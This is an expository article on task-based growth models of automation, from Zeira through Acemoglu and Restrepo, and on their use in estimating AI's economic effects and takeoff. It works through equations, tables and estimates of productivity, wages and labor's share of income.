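# Task-based growth models of automation and their use in models of AI takeoff

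## The economic concepts the models rest on

Task-based growth models describe what happens to economic growth when machines can do a rising share of the work that people do. They treat production as a long list of tasks, each performed by either people or machines, and automation as the transfer of a task from people to machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to AI, which they regard as the latest stage of a process at least 200 years old, running from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to the computer chip. This view lets economists check their assumptions against the history of automation.

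In their survey *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) find that in standard growth models, AI can slow growth, raise its rate once and permanently, make it accelerate forever, or produce infinite output at a finite date. They call the last outcome physically impossible, though an economy might follow such a path for a while. The outcome depends mostly on a few assumptions about how inputs combine.

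### Production, saving and productivity

A production function is an equation that gives the output of an economy for any combination of inputs. In the simplest version there are two inputs:

$$Y = F(K, L)$$

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software and other things people have made to produce more) and L is labor. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. Trammell and Korinek justify this by arguing that a second earth with the same workers and machines would presumably produce as much as the first.

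If a farm with ten workers adds only tractors, the first raises the harvest a great deal, but the twentieth sits idle most of the time. The extra output from one more unit of an input is that input's marginal product. Diminishing returns means that the marginal product falls as the input grows while the other inputs stay fixed.

Capital has one property that labor lacks in these models: people can make more of it out of output. If they save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year (depreciation), capital changes by

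$$\frac{dK}{dt} = sY - \delta K$$

With a fixed workforce and diminishing returns to capital, this process slows and eventually stops. Doubling the capital stock doubles the wear but less than doubles output, and therefore saving. At some point all saving goes into replacing worn-out capital. If people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, that point comes when the capital stock equals four years of output.

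Lasting growth in output per person therefore needs another source, which the models write as a multiplier A in front of the production function, so that Y = A·F(K, L). A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not account for. Economists measure its growth by taking the growth rate of output and subtracting the growth rates of capital and labor, each weighted by its share of income. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that TFP in the US private business sector grew 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023.

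Most of the models treat A as technology, but the measured remainder also includes other influences on output. For example, Jones (2015) reports in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that white men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 percent in 2008. He and his co-authors attribute 15 to 20 percent of the growth in output per worker over that period to the better use of talent across the economy, which required no new inventions. Models that explain where A comes from add an idea production function, an equation for how fast research raises A.

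The last concept is how output is divided between workers and owners of capital. In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, because if one firm paid a worker less than she adds to output, another firm would offer more. The labor share is the fraction of output paid as wages, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of machines and buildings. Under constant returns the two add up to one. Most of the models also assume that everyone has a job, so a collapse of wages in the equations may correspond to mass unemployment in reality, as Trammell and Korinek point out.

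### The elasticity of substitution

To get numbers out of a production function one has to choose a form for F. The most common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

The exponent α lies between zero and one. A 1 percent increase in capital raises output by α percent, so with α at one third, doubling the capital stock raises output by about 26 percent. Capital's share of income also equals α, however much capital there is. This simplifies the algebra, but it requires a strong assumption about how easily machines can substitute for workers.

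The elasticity of substitution, σ, makes that assumption explicit. Suppose one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other, and buyers respond by using σ percent more of it relative to the other. Read in the opposite direction, if an input becomes 1 percent more plentiful, its relative price has to fall by 1/σ percent before buyers take up the extra supply. Relative spending on it then changes by 1 − 1/σ percent. This number turns up so often that it has its own symbol:

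$$\rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The same logic governs household spending, which is where it is easiest to see.

- **σ below one.** Food and other goods replace each other badly. When food was scarce, it was so expensive that people spent a large part of their income on it, and as it became plentiful its share of spending shrank.
- **σ equal to one.** A household that sets aside a tenth of its income for restaurant meals buys twice as many when the price halves, and spends the same as before.
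- **σ above one.** Factory goods replace handmade goods easily. When the Industrial Revolution made factory goods plentiful, people spent a larger share of their income on them.

The first and third examples come from Trammell and Korinek. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one. Some introductory texts use "complements" more loosely, for any two inputs that make each other more productive. When σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

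The CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, lets the modeler pick any σ:

$$Y = A\left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The weight a lies between zero and one. As σ approaches one, ρ approaches zero and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas with α = a. Multiplying each input by its marginal product gives its income, and dividing capital's income by labor's gives the ratio of the capital share to the labor share, (a/(1−a))·(K/L)^ρ. When ρ is negative, raising capital per worker lowers the capital share.

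The table shows how strongly the effect of a hundredfold increase in capital depends on σ. A is 1, the weight a is one half and labor is 100 units. Each cell gives output, followed by the capital share.

| | K = 100 | K = 1,000 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 100; 50% | 182; 9% | 198; 1% |
| σ = 1 | 100; 50% | 316; 50% | 1,000; 50% |
| σ = 2 | 100; 50% | 433; 76% | 3,025; 91% |

If the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, output cannot exceed 200 however many machines are added, because labor is fixed at 100 units and machines are a poor substitute for it. If σ is 2, output has no upper limit, and capital accumulation alone can in principle sustain growth, provided people save enough to more than offset depreciation.

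### Balanced growth and Kaldor's facts

A balanced growth path is a state in which every quantity in the model grows at a constant rate (possibly zero). Take the Cobb-Douglas function with a fixed number of workers, and let A grow at the rate g_A. Output then grows at g_A plus α times the growth rate of capital. On a balanced path capital and output grow at the same rate, so

$$g_Y = g_A + \alpha g_Y \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

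Output per person grows faster than A because better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again. With Jones and Tonetti's figures of 1.2 percent for TFP growth and 0.35 for the average capital share, the formula gives growth of a little over 1.8 percent a year. Actual growth has been close to that. According to Jones, US output per person has grown by around 2 percent a year since 1870, from about $3,000 to more than $50,000 in 2014, at constant prices.

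Balanced growth is harder to get when σ differs from one. As the table above shows, if capital per worker keeps rising and σ is below one, the capital share falls toward zero. Trammell and Korinek describe the standard solution, which dates to Hirofumi Uzawa's 1961 work. Technology has to act as though it multiplied the number of workers, so that "effective labor" keeps pace with capital. Economists call this labor-augmenting progress.

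Economists care about balanced growth because the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a list of "stylized facts" in 1961 that any growth model ought to reproduce. Output per worker and capital per worker grow at steady rates, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and the division of income between capital and labor show no long-run trend. Machines took over much human work during the twentieth century, yet growth did not speed up much and the capital share did not rise. A model in which automation steadily raises the growth rate or the capital share has to explain why it did not do so in that century.

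Kaldor's paper contains no data, as Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) note in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*. He was summarizing patterns he saw in other people's work. Their own check on the United States and the United Kingdom after the Second World War mostly supports his facts, with exceptions. Growth per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, the British capital-output ratio has risen (largely because of house prices), and the American labor share has fallen since 1990.

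That last exception has since grown. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), defines the labor share as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the share in the nonfarm business sector was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, puts the same series at about 65 percent in the early 1950s. Output per hour grew by 2.1 percent a year between late 2019 and mid-2026, exactly its average since 1947. Growth has therefore stayed closer to constant than the labor share has, and a model no longer fails the test just because it predicts a slowly falling labor share.

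Growth has not always been steady. In Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States combined, output per person grew by 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820 and by 1.94 percent a year between 1900 and 2006. Kaldor's facts describe one period of history, and a growth model has to fit that period but need not predict that steady growth will continue.

### Tasks, jobs and takeoff models

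A task is a unit of work required for production that either labor or capital can do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of reviewing a contract and taking a patient's history. A job is a bundle of tasks. A lawyer, for example, reviews contracts, advises clients and argues in court, so software that takes over contract review leaves her with the other two tasks. An industry groups firms by what they sell and employs people in many different jobs. An economy may therefore automate half its tasks while eliminating few jobs entirely and no industries.

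Tasks also outlast the methods people use for them. Farmers have always had to till the soil, and Jones and Tonetti trace how they did it first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

In the models, tasks take the place that capital and labor had in the CES function:

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\rho}\, di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Each task is labeled by a number i between zero and one, and Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done. Capital does a fraction β of the tasks and labor does the rest. The parameter σ measures how easily the output of one task can replace that of another.

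Neither β nor σ appears in official statistics. To track β over time, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool identify which tasks each industry had automated and when, a measurement they call heroic. Economists have firmer evidence on a quantity related to σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that supports a mean of 0.3 and recent studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat such figures as an upper limit for σ between tasks, because when machines get cheaper, firms can also assign more tasks to them, which makes capital and labor look more substitutable than the tasks are. They settle on 0.3 for σ.

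They also cite computers as evidence. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, as one would expect with σ below one. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of one. The common assumption that σ is below one thus has decent support, but its exact value is uncertain within a fairly wide range.

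A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI and the economy change as AI takes over human work. Korinek and colleagues name Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model as one example. The task framework suits these models because AI learns to do some tasks before others. A modeler can use β to describe any stage between no automation and full automation, and σ to describe how much the tasks still left to people hold back the rest.

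### Notation

The literature is careless with letters. Trammell and Korinek write ε for the elasticity of substitution, and Herrendorf and colleagues use β for the patience of households. Here each symbol keeps one meaning:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks; below one they are complements, above one substitutes |
| ρ | (σ − 1)/σ, the matching exponent; negative when tasks are complements |
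| α | The capital share, where it is a fixed exponent |
| β | The automation share, the fraction of tasks that capital does |
| A | Total factor productivity; in models of research, the stock of ideas |
| φ | The effect of existing knowledge on the next discovery; negative if ideas get harder to find |
| λ | The response of the flow of discoveries to research input |

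## Zeira's model: machines replace labor task by task

Economists who model automation mostly build on Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), an article about why some countries are so much richer than others. Zeira studied inventions that let producers use less labor but require more capital. In his model, firms make a final good out of many intermediate goods, and they choose either workers or a machine to produce each intermediate good. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, trace the foundations of today's task models to this article and note that Zeira's intermediate goods are much like tasks.

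Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit the first task model to Champernowne in 1961. Zeira later put the idea into a model of a whole growing economy, where the wage affects how many machines firms buy and the machines in turn affect the wage.

### Who buys a machine

A firm does not buy a machine just because someone has invented it. Suppose a machine that does one worker's task takes m units of capital, and each unit costs R a year in interest and wear. If the yearly wage is w, the machine saves money only if

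$$R\,m \le w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m \le \frac{w}{R}$$

What matters is therefore the wage relative to the cost of capital. If both double, no firm changes its mind.

Workers use tools as well, so Zeira (2006), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, used a fuller version of the condition. If the manual method takes k units of capital and l units of labor, a firm switches when

$$\frac{m-k}{l} \le \frac{w}{R}$$

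The left side is the extra capital needed for each worker the machine replaces. If a machine costs $160,000 and replaces two workers and $10,000 worth of tools, the extra capital is $75,000 per worker. At a capital cost of 20 percent a year, the machine pays for itself wherever a worker earns more than $15,000 a year.

In Zeira's model, wages rise after firms buy machines. The machines produce more of the automated goods, which makes labor in the remaining tasks more valuable. Displaced workers also crowd into those tasks, which alone would lower pay, but the extra machine output has a larger effect. Higher wages then make it worthwhile to automate tasks for which machines had been too expensive.

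Whether this feedback lasts depends on the economy's overall productivity. In the 2006 model, some jobs, such as an engineer's or a chief executive's, need ever more expensive machines, and the return on capital falls as firms get closer to automating them. The return stays above zero, and if its lowest level is still high enough to keep households saving, growth continues forever. In a less productive economy, growth eventually stops, and in a very unproductive one, no firm ever buys the first machine. Monopolies also slow the process by holding down wages. Zeira suggests that the end of feudal monopolies might have helped start the Industrial Revolution, though he calls this idea very preliminary.

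### Rich and poor countries

The 1998 article's two main results are that only countries with high productivity adopt the labor-saving machines, and that adoption then considerably widens the productivity gap between countries. Wages are higher where productivity is higher, so the same machine can save money in one country but not in another.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Take two countries that borrow at the same interest rate. Without machines, a worker produces $10,000 a year in one and $20,000 in the other, and earns the same amount. Now someone invents machines for half of the tasks. Each machine costs $15,000 a year and does as much as one worker. Firms in the poorer country ignore them, while firms in the richer country buy them. Assume also that production across tasks is Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, as in Zeira's 2006 model. Competition then raises the richer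 country's wage until the geometric mean of the two costs per task equals its productivity:

$$\sqrt{15{,}000 \times w} = 20{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 26{,}700$$

Half of all income now goes to the owners of the machines, so output per worker is twice the wage, or about $53,300. The gap in output has grown from twofold to more than fivefold, while the gap in wages has grown only from twofold to about 2.7-fold.

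*Workers, Machines and Economic Growth* (Zeira 1995), an earlier version of the article, claimed that even small differences between countries could cause large and persistent differences in output. In the example, if productivity is $14,900 in one country and $15,100 in the other, only the second buys machines, and it produces about twice as much per worker. Its wage is only 2 percent higher, though, because nearly all the extra output pays for the machines. If foreigners own them, people in the second country are hardly better off. The jump is this abrupt only because every machine in the example costs the same. With a range of prices, the gap would open gradually.

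Some evidence suggests that labor costs steer technology in this way. Alesina, Battisti and Zeira (2015), in *Technology and Labor Regulations*, studied countries whose labor market rules narrow the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers. Their model implies that such countries have more advanced technology in low-skill sectors and less advanced technology in high-skill ones, and they report that data on capital, productivity and patents fit this prediction. But countries with strict labor rules differ from others in many ways, so the comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much of the gap between rich and poor countries it explains.

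### From tasks to a Cobb-Douglas function

Later authors usually work with a simpler version, in which the modeler decides which tasks machines do. Aghion and colleagues write output as a product of n tasks:

$$Y = A\,X_1^{\alpha_1} X_2^{\alpha_2} \cdots X_n^{\alpha_n}, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_n = 1$$

X_i is the amount of task i done, and α_i is the task's weight. Producing one unit of a task takes one unit of capital if the task is automated and one unit of labor if it is not. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so a fraction α_i of all spending goes to task i, whatever that task costs.

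The next step is to divide the machines among the automated tasks. One more machine in task i adds α_i·Y/K_i to output, where K_i is the capital already working there. If this number were higher in one task than in another, moving a machine across would raise output. At the best assignment it is therefore equal everywhere, which means that each automated task gets capital in proportion to its weight. The same reasoning applies to workers. Let α be the combined weight of the automated tasks. Then

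$$K_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha}K \quad\text{(automated)}, \qquad L_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha}L \quad\text{(not automated)}$$

If a bakery has automated only milling, with a weight of 0.2, and kneading, with a weight of 0.1, then α is 0.3 and milling gets two thirds of the capital.

Putting these amounts back into the product gives

$$Y = A \prod_{\text{automated}} \left(\frac{\alpha_i K}{\alpha}\right)^{\alpha_i} \prod_{\text{not automated}} \left(\frac{\alpha_i L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\alpha_i}$$

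K appears once for every automated task, and its exponents add up to α. The exponents on L add up to 1−α. Everything else is a number C that depends only on the weights and on which tasks are automated:

$$Y = C\,A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}, \qquad C = \frac{\alpha_1^{\alpha_1}\alpha_2^{\alpha_2}\cdots\alpha_n^{\alpha_n}}{\alpha^{\alpha}(1-\alpha)^{1-\alpha}}$$

This is the Cobb-Douglas function. In the textbook version, economists choose the exponent α to match capital's share of income, but here α measures how much of the work machines do. If all tasks have equal weight, α equals the automation share β.

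Aghion and colleagues drop C as unimportant, which is harmless as long as α stays the same. It matters when α changes. Hairault (2026), in *Un Modèle de croissance avec automatisation des tâches*, a set of lecture slides, keeps it in the equations. With C included, one can work out what happens to output if machines take over slightly more tasks while K and L stay fixed. Output rises only if

$$\frac{K}{\beta} > \frac{L}{1-\beta}$$

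The inequality holds when each automated task has more capital than each manual task has labor. In a competitive market, the left side divided by the right side equals w/R, so the inequality is the same as Zeira's adoption condition for a machine that takes one unit of capital. The simplified model assumes this condition holds.

### Growth and the capital multiplier

Since the tasks add up to a Cobb-Douglas function, the usual balanced growth formula applies. If A grows at the rate g while α and the saving rate stay fixed, output per person grows in the long run at

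$$g_y = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}$$

This holds even if the population grows, provided a constant fraction of people work.

The factor 1/(1−α) is a multiplier, and one can build it up in rounds. Suppose A grows by 1.3 percent a year, close to the estimate of 1.2 percent for American businesses, and α is one third. Better technology raises output by 1.3 percent. People save part of the extra output, so in time capital also grows by 1.3 percent, which adds another 0.43 percent to output. Saving out of that adds 0.14 percent, and so on:

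$$g\,(1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \alpha^3 + \dots) = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}$$

The rounds add up to about 2.0 percent. With more tasks automated, each round is a larger fraction of the one before, because the new machines help with more of the work. The table keeps g at 1.3 percent and changes only α. The last column shows how much long-run output per worker rises if people save a tenth more, say 22 percent of output instead of 20. It uses a formula derived by Hairault, in which a 1 percent rise in the saving rate raises long-run output by α/(1−α) percent.

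| Weight of automated tasks (α) | Growth per person | Years to double | Gain from saving a tenth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.0% | 36 | 5% |
| 1/2 | 2.6% | 27 | 10% |
| 2/3 | 3.9% | 18 | 21% |

Raising α from one third to two thirds permanently doubles the growth rate, even if the pace of invention doesn't change. At α = 1 the denominator is zero, so the formula no longer applies.

The formula also gives zero growth whenever g is zero, however many tasks are automated, because it holds α fixed. In Zeira's 2006 model, general productivity never changes, but a productive enough economy still grows forever because firms keep automating new tasks. Growth from automation alone has a drawback, however. Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge that the Solow residual, another name for measured TFP growth, is zero in the 1998 model. In reality it is clearly positive, and in the simplified version a growing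 A makes it so.

### The conflict with Kaldor's facts

Another shortcoming of the 1998 model, which Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge, is that labor's share of income goes to zero in the long run. The simplified version has the same problem because each task always receives the same fraction of spending. When machines take over a task with a weight of 2 percent, 2 percent of national income passes permanently from workers to the owners of capital, and the growth multiplier rises. Martinez (2019) writes in *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares* that the model necessarily implies rising capital shares and accelerating growth.

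These effects would be easy to see in the data if they had occurred. In Hairault's slides, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If that fraction is 2 percent and a third of tasks are automated at the start, the automated share reaches 76 percent after fifty years. Even if automation stopped there, growth would settle at about 5.4 percent a year. By contrast, American growth per person stayed near 2 percent a year through the twentieth century, and the capital share showed no clear trend for most of that time.

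The recent fall in the American labor share gives the model only limited support. If all income that doesn't go to workers counts as capital income, α has risen from about 0.35 in the early 1950s to 0.47 in 2026. With g at 1.3 percent, long-run growth should therefore have risen from 2.0 to about 2.5 percent, but growth in output per hour has not increased in this way. Slower growth in A could have hidden the effect, but only if the two changes cancelled almost perfectly.

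A model can keep Cobb-Douglas production and still match Kaldor's facts. Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares (2022) let the price of automation differ from task to task, and find only one pattern of prices that allows automation to continue alongside steady growth and stable income shares. Zeira (2006) instead adds a service that is never automated, so labor's share still falls in industry but not in the economy as a whole.

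The two best-known fixes come from Acemoglu and Restrepo and from Aghion and colleagues. In the first, people keep inventing new tasks for labor while machines take over old ones. In the second, tasks are complements, so the share of spending on automated tasks shrinks as machines make them cheaper.

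## Acemoglu and Restrepo: automation against the creation of new tasks

In Zeira's model, the list of tasks is fixed. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018) lets people create new tasks, which workers do at first. Computer repair and spreadsheet data entry, for example, did not exist in 1900. If such tasks appear fast enough, automation can continue indefinitely without pushing labor's share of income toward zero.

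### A moving range of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo place tasks on a number line, with newer tasks further to the right. The economy uses only the tasks between N − 1 and N. When someone invents a new task, N rises and the oldest task drops out, so the range always has length one. Many of the new tasks are better versions of old ones, such as bookkeeping with a spreadsheet instead of a ledger.

A second number, I, marks the automation threshold. Machines can do the tasks up to I, and only people can do those between I and N. If firms use every machine available to them, the automation share is

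$$\beta = I - (N - 1)$$

With N = 10 and I = 9.4, the range of tasks runs from 9 to 10 and machines do 40 percent of them. Inventions that automate a task raise I and therefore β, while those that create a task raise N and lower β.

The model also needs a reason for workers to get the new tasks. A unit of capital produces one unit of any task it can do, while a worker produces γ(i) units of task i, and γ(i) rises with i. People therefore have a comparative advantage in newer tasks, meaning that they do best there relative to machines. If a worker costs w and a unit of capital costs R, one unit of task i costs w/γ(i) by hand and R by machine. Firms want both kinds of invention only if

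$$\gamma(I) < \frac{w}{R} < \gamma(N)$$

The left half is Zeira's adoption condition. The right half means that a worker does the newest task more cheaply than a machine does the old task that the new one replaces. When wages are very high, firms do not benefit from adopting new tasks that need people.

### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Automation affects the demand for labor in two opposite ways. It moves tasks from workers to machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also makes production cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more labor in the tasks that people still do, which they call the productivity effect. Separately, the creation of new tasks raises the demand for labor by giving people work that did not exist before, which is the reinstatement effect.

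The size of these effects is easiest to see when σ = 1 and all tasks have equal weight. Labor then receives a fraction 1 − β of output, so the wage is w = (1 − β)Y/L. For a small rise in β, written Δβ, the wage changes by

$$\frac{\Delta w}{w} \approx \frac{\Delta Y}{Y} - \frac{\Delta\beta}{1-\beta}$$

The first term depends on how good the machine is, but the second term, the displacement effect, does not. With capital and labor fixed, output rises by Δβ times the logarithm of the ratio of the cost by hand to the cost by machine. A machine that saves almost nothing therefore adds almost nothing to output, but it displaces as many workers as one that saves a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call such inventions "so-so technologies".

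The table shows what happens to wages if machines take over another 1 percent of all tasks, starting from β = 1/3.

| Cost saving in the automated tasks | Productivity effect | Displacement effect | Wage, capital fixed | Wage, capital available at constant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1% | −1.5% | −1.4% | +0.2% |
| 30% | +0.4% | −1.5% | −1.1% | +0.5% |
| 80% | +1.6% | −1.5% | +0.1% | +2.4% |
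| 90% | +2.3% | −1.5% | +0.8% | +3.5% |

With capital fixed, wages rise only if the cost saving from automation exceeds about 78 percent. In Zeira's model, wages rise after firms buy machines because the capital stock can grow. If investors supply more capital whenever its return rises, the return falls back to its original level and the gains go to labor, the one input that nobody can accumulate. This adjustment takes years, however, and labor's share of income still falls.

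New tasks have the opposite effect to displacement. If new tasks that only people can do replace 1 percent of tasks, all previously done by machines, wages rise by 1.5 percent, plus whatever the new tasks add to output. If an equal amount of automation happens at the same time, β does not change, and the productivity gains from both remain.

### How research can keep the two in balance

For steady growth, N and I have to move at the same speed. To see why this is enough, assume that each step to the right raises a worker's productivity by the same percentage, so that γ(i) = e^{bi}, where b is a constant. Firms spread capital evenly over the automated tasks and assign workers to the others so as to get the most output. The sum over all tasks then becomes

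$$Y = \left[\beta^{1/\sigma}K^{\rho} + c\,(e^{bN}L)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here c is constant as long as β is. N appears only in the term that multiplies L, so inventing new tasks is labor-augmenting progress, which balanced growth requires when σ differs from one. Output per person grows at b times the speed at which N rises, capital per person grows at the same rate, and the income shares stay constant even though machines take over tasks every year.

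This requires a fairly large productivity gap between the newest and oldest tasks. If inventors replace 1 percent of all tasks a year and output per person grows by 2 percent a year, b has to be 2, which makes a worker about 7.4 times as productive at the newest task as at the oldest. If they replace 2 percent of tasks a year, a factor of about 2.7 is enough for the same growth.

Nothing so far makes N and I move at the same speed. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, they do so because firms choose what to research based on profit. If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks for a while, productivity rises more than wages, so labor becomes cheap relative to what it produces. Automating another task then saves firms less money, and creating a new task for people earns them more, so researchers move from automation to new tasks until the two are back in balance. If new tasks outpace automation,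 labor becomes expensive and researchers move the other way.

This self-correction works only if researchers can switch between the two kinds of work, new tasks are not much harder to invent than machines, and people are better than machines at tasks that nobody has thought of yet. The long-run cost of capital must also not be too low relative to wages, or the 2018 model ends with machines doing every task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mechanism a powerful force toward balanced growth but add that there is no guarantee it is powerful enough.

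### American labor demand since 1947

In the 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure these forces in the United States by splitting the growth of total wages per person into parts. The productivity effect is the growth of output per person. To estimate the displacement and reinstatement effects, they looked at changes in labor's share of income in about 60 industries. They removed the part of each change due to changes in wages and the cost of capital, assuming an elasticity of 0.8, and attributed the rest to changes in which tasks labor and capital perform. They counted this remainder as displacement where it was negative over a five-year window and as reinstatement where it was positive.

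| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total wages per person | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

Shifts between industries and changes in the prices of capital and labor account for the small remainder. For four decades after the war, new tasks almost exactly made up for automation, as balanced growth requires. After 1987 displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed, and over thirty years the difference lowered labor demand by about 10 percent. In manufacturing alone, displacement reduced labor demand by about 1.1 percent a year. Still, slower productivity growth explains most of the slowdown in wages, roughly 0.9 of the 1.2 percentage points.

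The method's obvious weakness is that nobody observed any tasks. If a firm gains market power and raises its prices, labor's share falls, and the calculation counts this as displacement. If an industry automates some tasks and creates others within the same five years, the calculation captures only the net effect, so both effects may be larger than the table's estimates. The early balance fits the theory well, but the later figures show no sign yet of the self-correction, even though labor's falling share should have made new tasks more profitable.

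### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate for AI

Acemoglu applied the framework to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024. He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small fall in the cost of one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of GDP:

$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{GDP share of the affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving in them}$$

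If tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP become 15 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.75 percent. This productivity effect does not depend on σ for small changes, but it does for large ones. If σ is below one, tasks make up a smaller share of GDP as they get cheaper, so further savings in them raise TFP by less.

Acemoglu estimated the share of affected tasks by multiplying two numbers. A study of large language models put the tasks exposed to AI at 19.9 percent of GDP, where exposed means that AI could considerably shorten the time they take. A study of computer vision found that using AI would pay for itself in 23 percent of the tasks where it was possible. The product is 4.6 percent of GDP. To estimate the cost saving on these tasks, he multiplied the average labor cost saving in two experiments with office workers, 27 percent, by labor's 57 percent share of the cost of such tasks. Multiplying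 the task share by the cost saving gives a TFP gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The published version gives an upper limit of 0.66 percent.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he expects GDP to rise by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade. That is more than the gain in TFP because AI also attracts investment.

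Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed the inputs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Range in Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Part of these where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |

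Their central estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's. TFP in American business has grown 1.2 percent a year since 1950, so an increase of that size would raise growth by more than half, while Acemoglu's would be hard to notice.

The change in the second row has the best argument behind it. The 23 percent figure is the share of possible uses that were cost-effective at the time, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that the cost of computing has fallen by 22 percent a year. At that rate, about half of the possible uses would be cost-effective within ten years. Making only this change to Acemoglu's formula gives 1.5 percent over the decade.

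The first row accounts for the largest part of the gap, but the case for it is weaker. The 60 percent comes from a study that rated the abilities people need at work rather than the tasks they do, and it is not a share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. The third row depends on whether to include an experiment in which programmers became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu left it out because it tested one narrowly defined programming task.

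As a check, Aghion and Bunel looked at how earlier technologies affected productivity growth. It rose by 1.3 percentage points a year in Europe when factories reorganized around electric motors in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI had similar effects, it would raise growth by somewhat more than their formula suggests. But whether AI will resemble electricity is disputed, so the comparison is limited evidence.

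Both estimates leave out AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel expect that effect to raise growth permanently, while cheaper production of goods raises it only until firms have adopted the technology. They also warn that a few large companies' control of data and computing power could hold growth back. A post on the forum LessWrong, *contra acemoglu on ai*, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the channels that matter most. The objection is fair as a criticism of the scope of his conclusion. The calculation itself describes what happens if AI makes a known set of tasks cheaper. Its inputs all come from studies of systems that existed by early 2024, and it has no term for systems that learn to do more tasks during the decade.

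### If machines can do the new tasks too

The balance between automation and new tasks depends on people getting the new tasks first. Some simple bookkeeping shows how much. Suppose inventors replace a fraction ν of all tasks each year, machines take over a fraction θ of labor's tasks each year, and machines can do a fraction q of the new tasks from the day they appear. As long as the tasks that drop out are ones that machines were doing, labor's share of tasks settles at

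$$1 - \beta = \frac{(1-q)\,\nu}{\theta}$$

With ν at 1.2 percent, θ at 2 percent and q at zero, people end up doing 60 percent of all tasks. If machines can do half of the new tasks as soon as they are created (q = 0.5), people end up doing 30 percent. If machines can do all of them (q = 1), people's share falls toward zero, halving every 35 years, however many tasks inventors create.

The main argument that q is low is historical. *New Frontiers* (Autor and colleagues, 2024) found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about half of the growth in American employment since 1980 to occupations with new job titles. A plausible reason for the pattern is that nobody has worked out exactly how to do a new task, and until recently engineers could build a machine for a task only after someone had worked that out.

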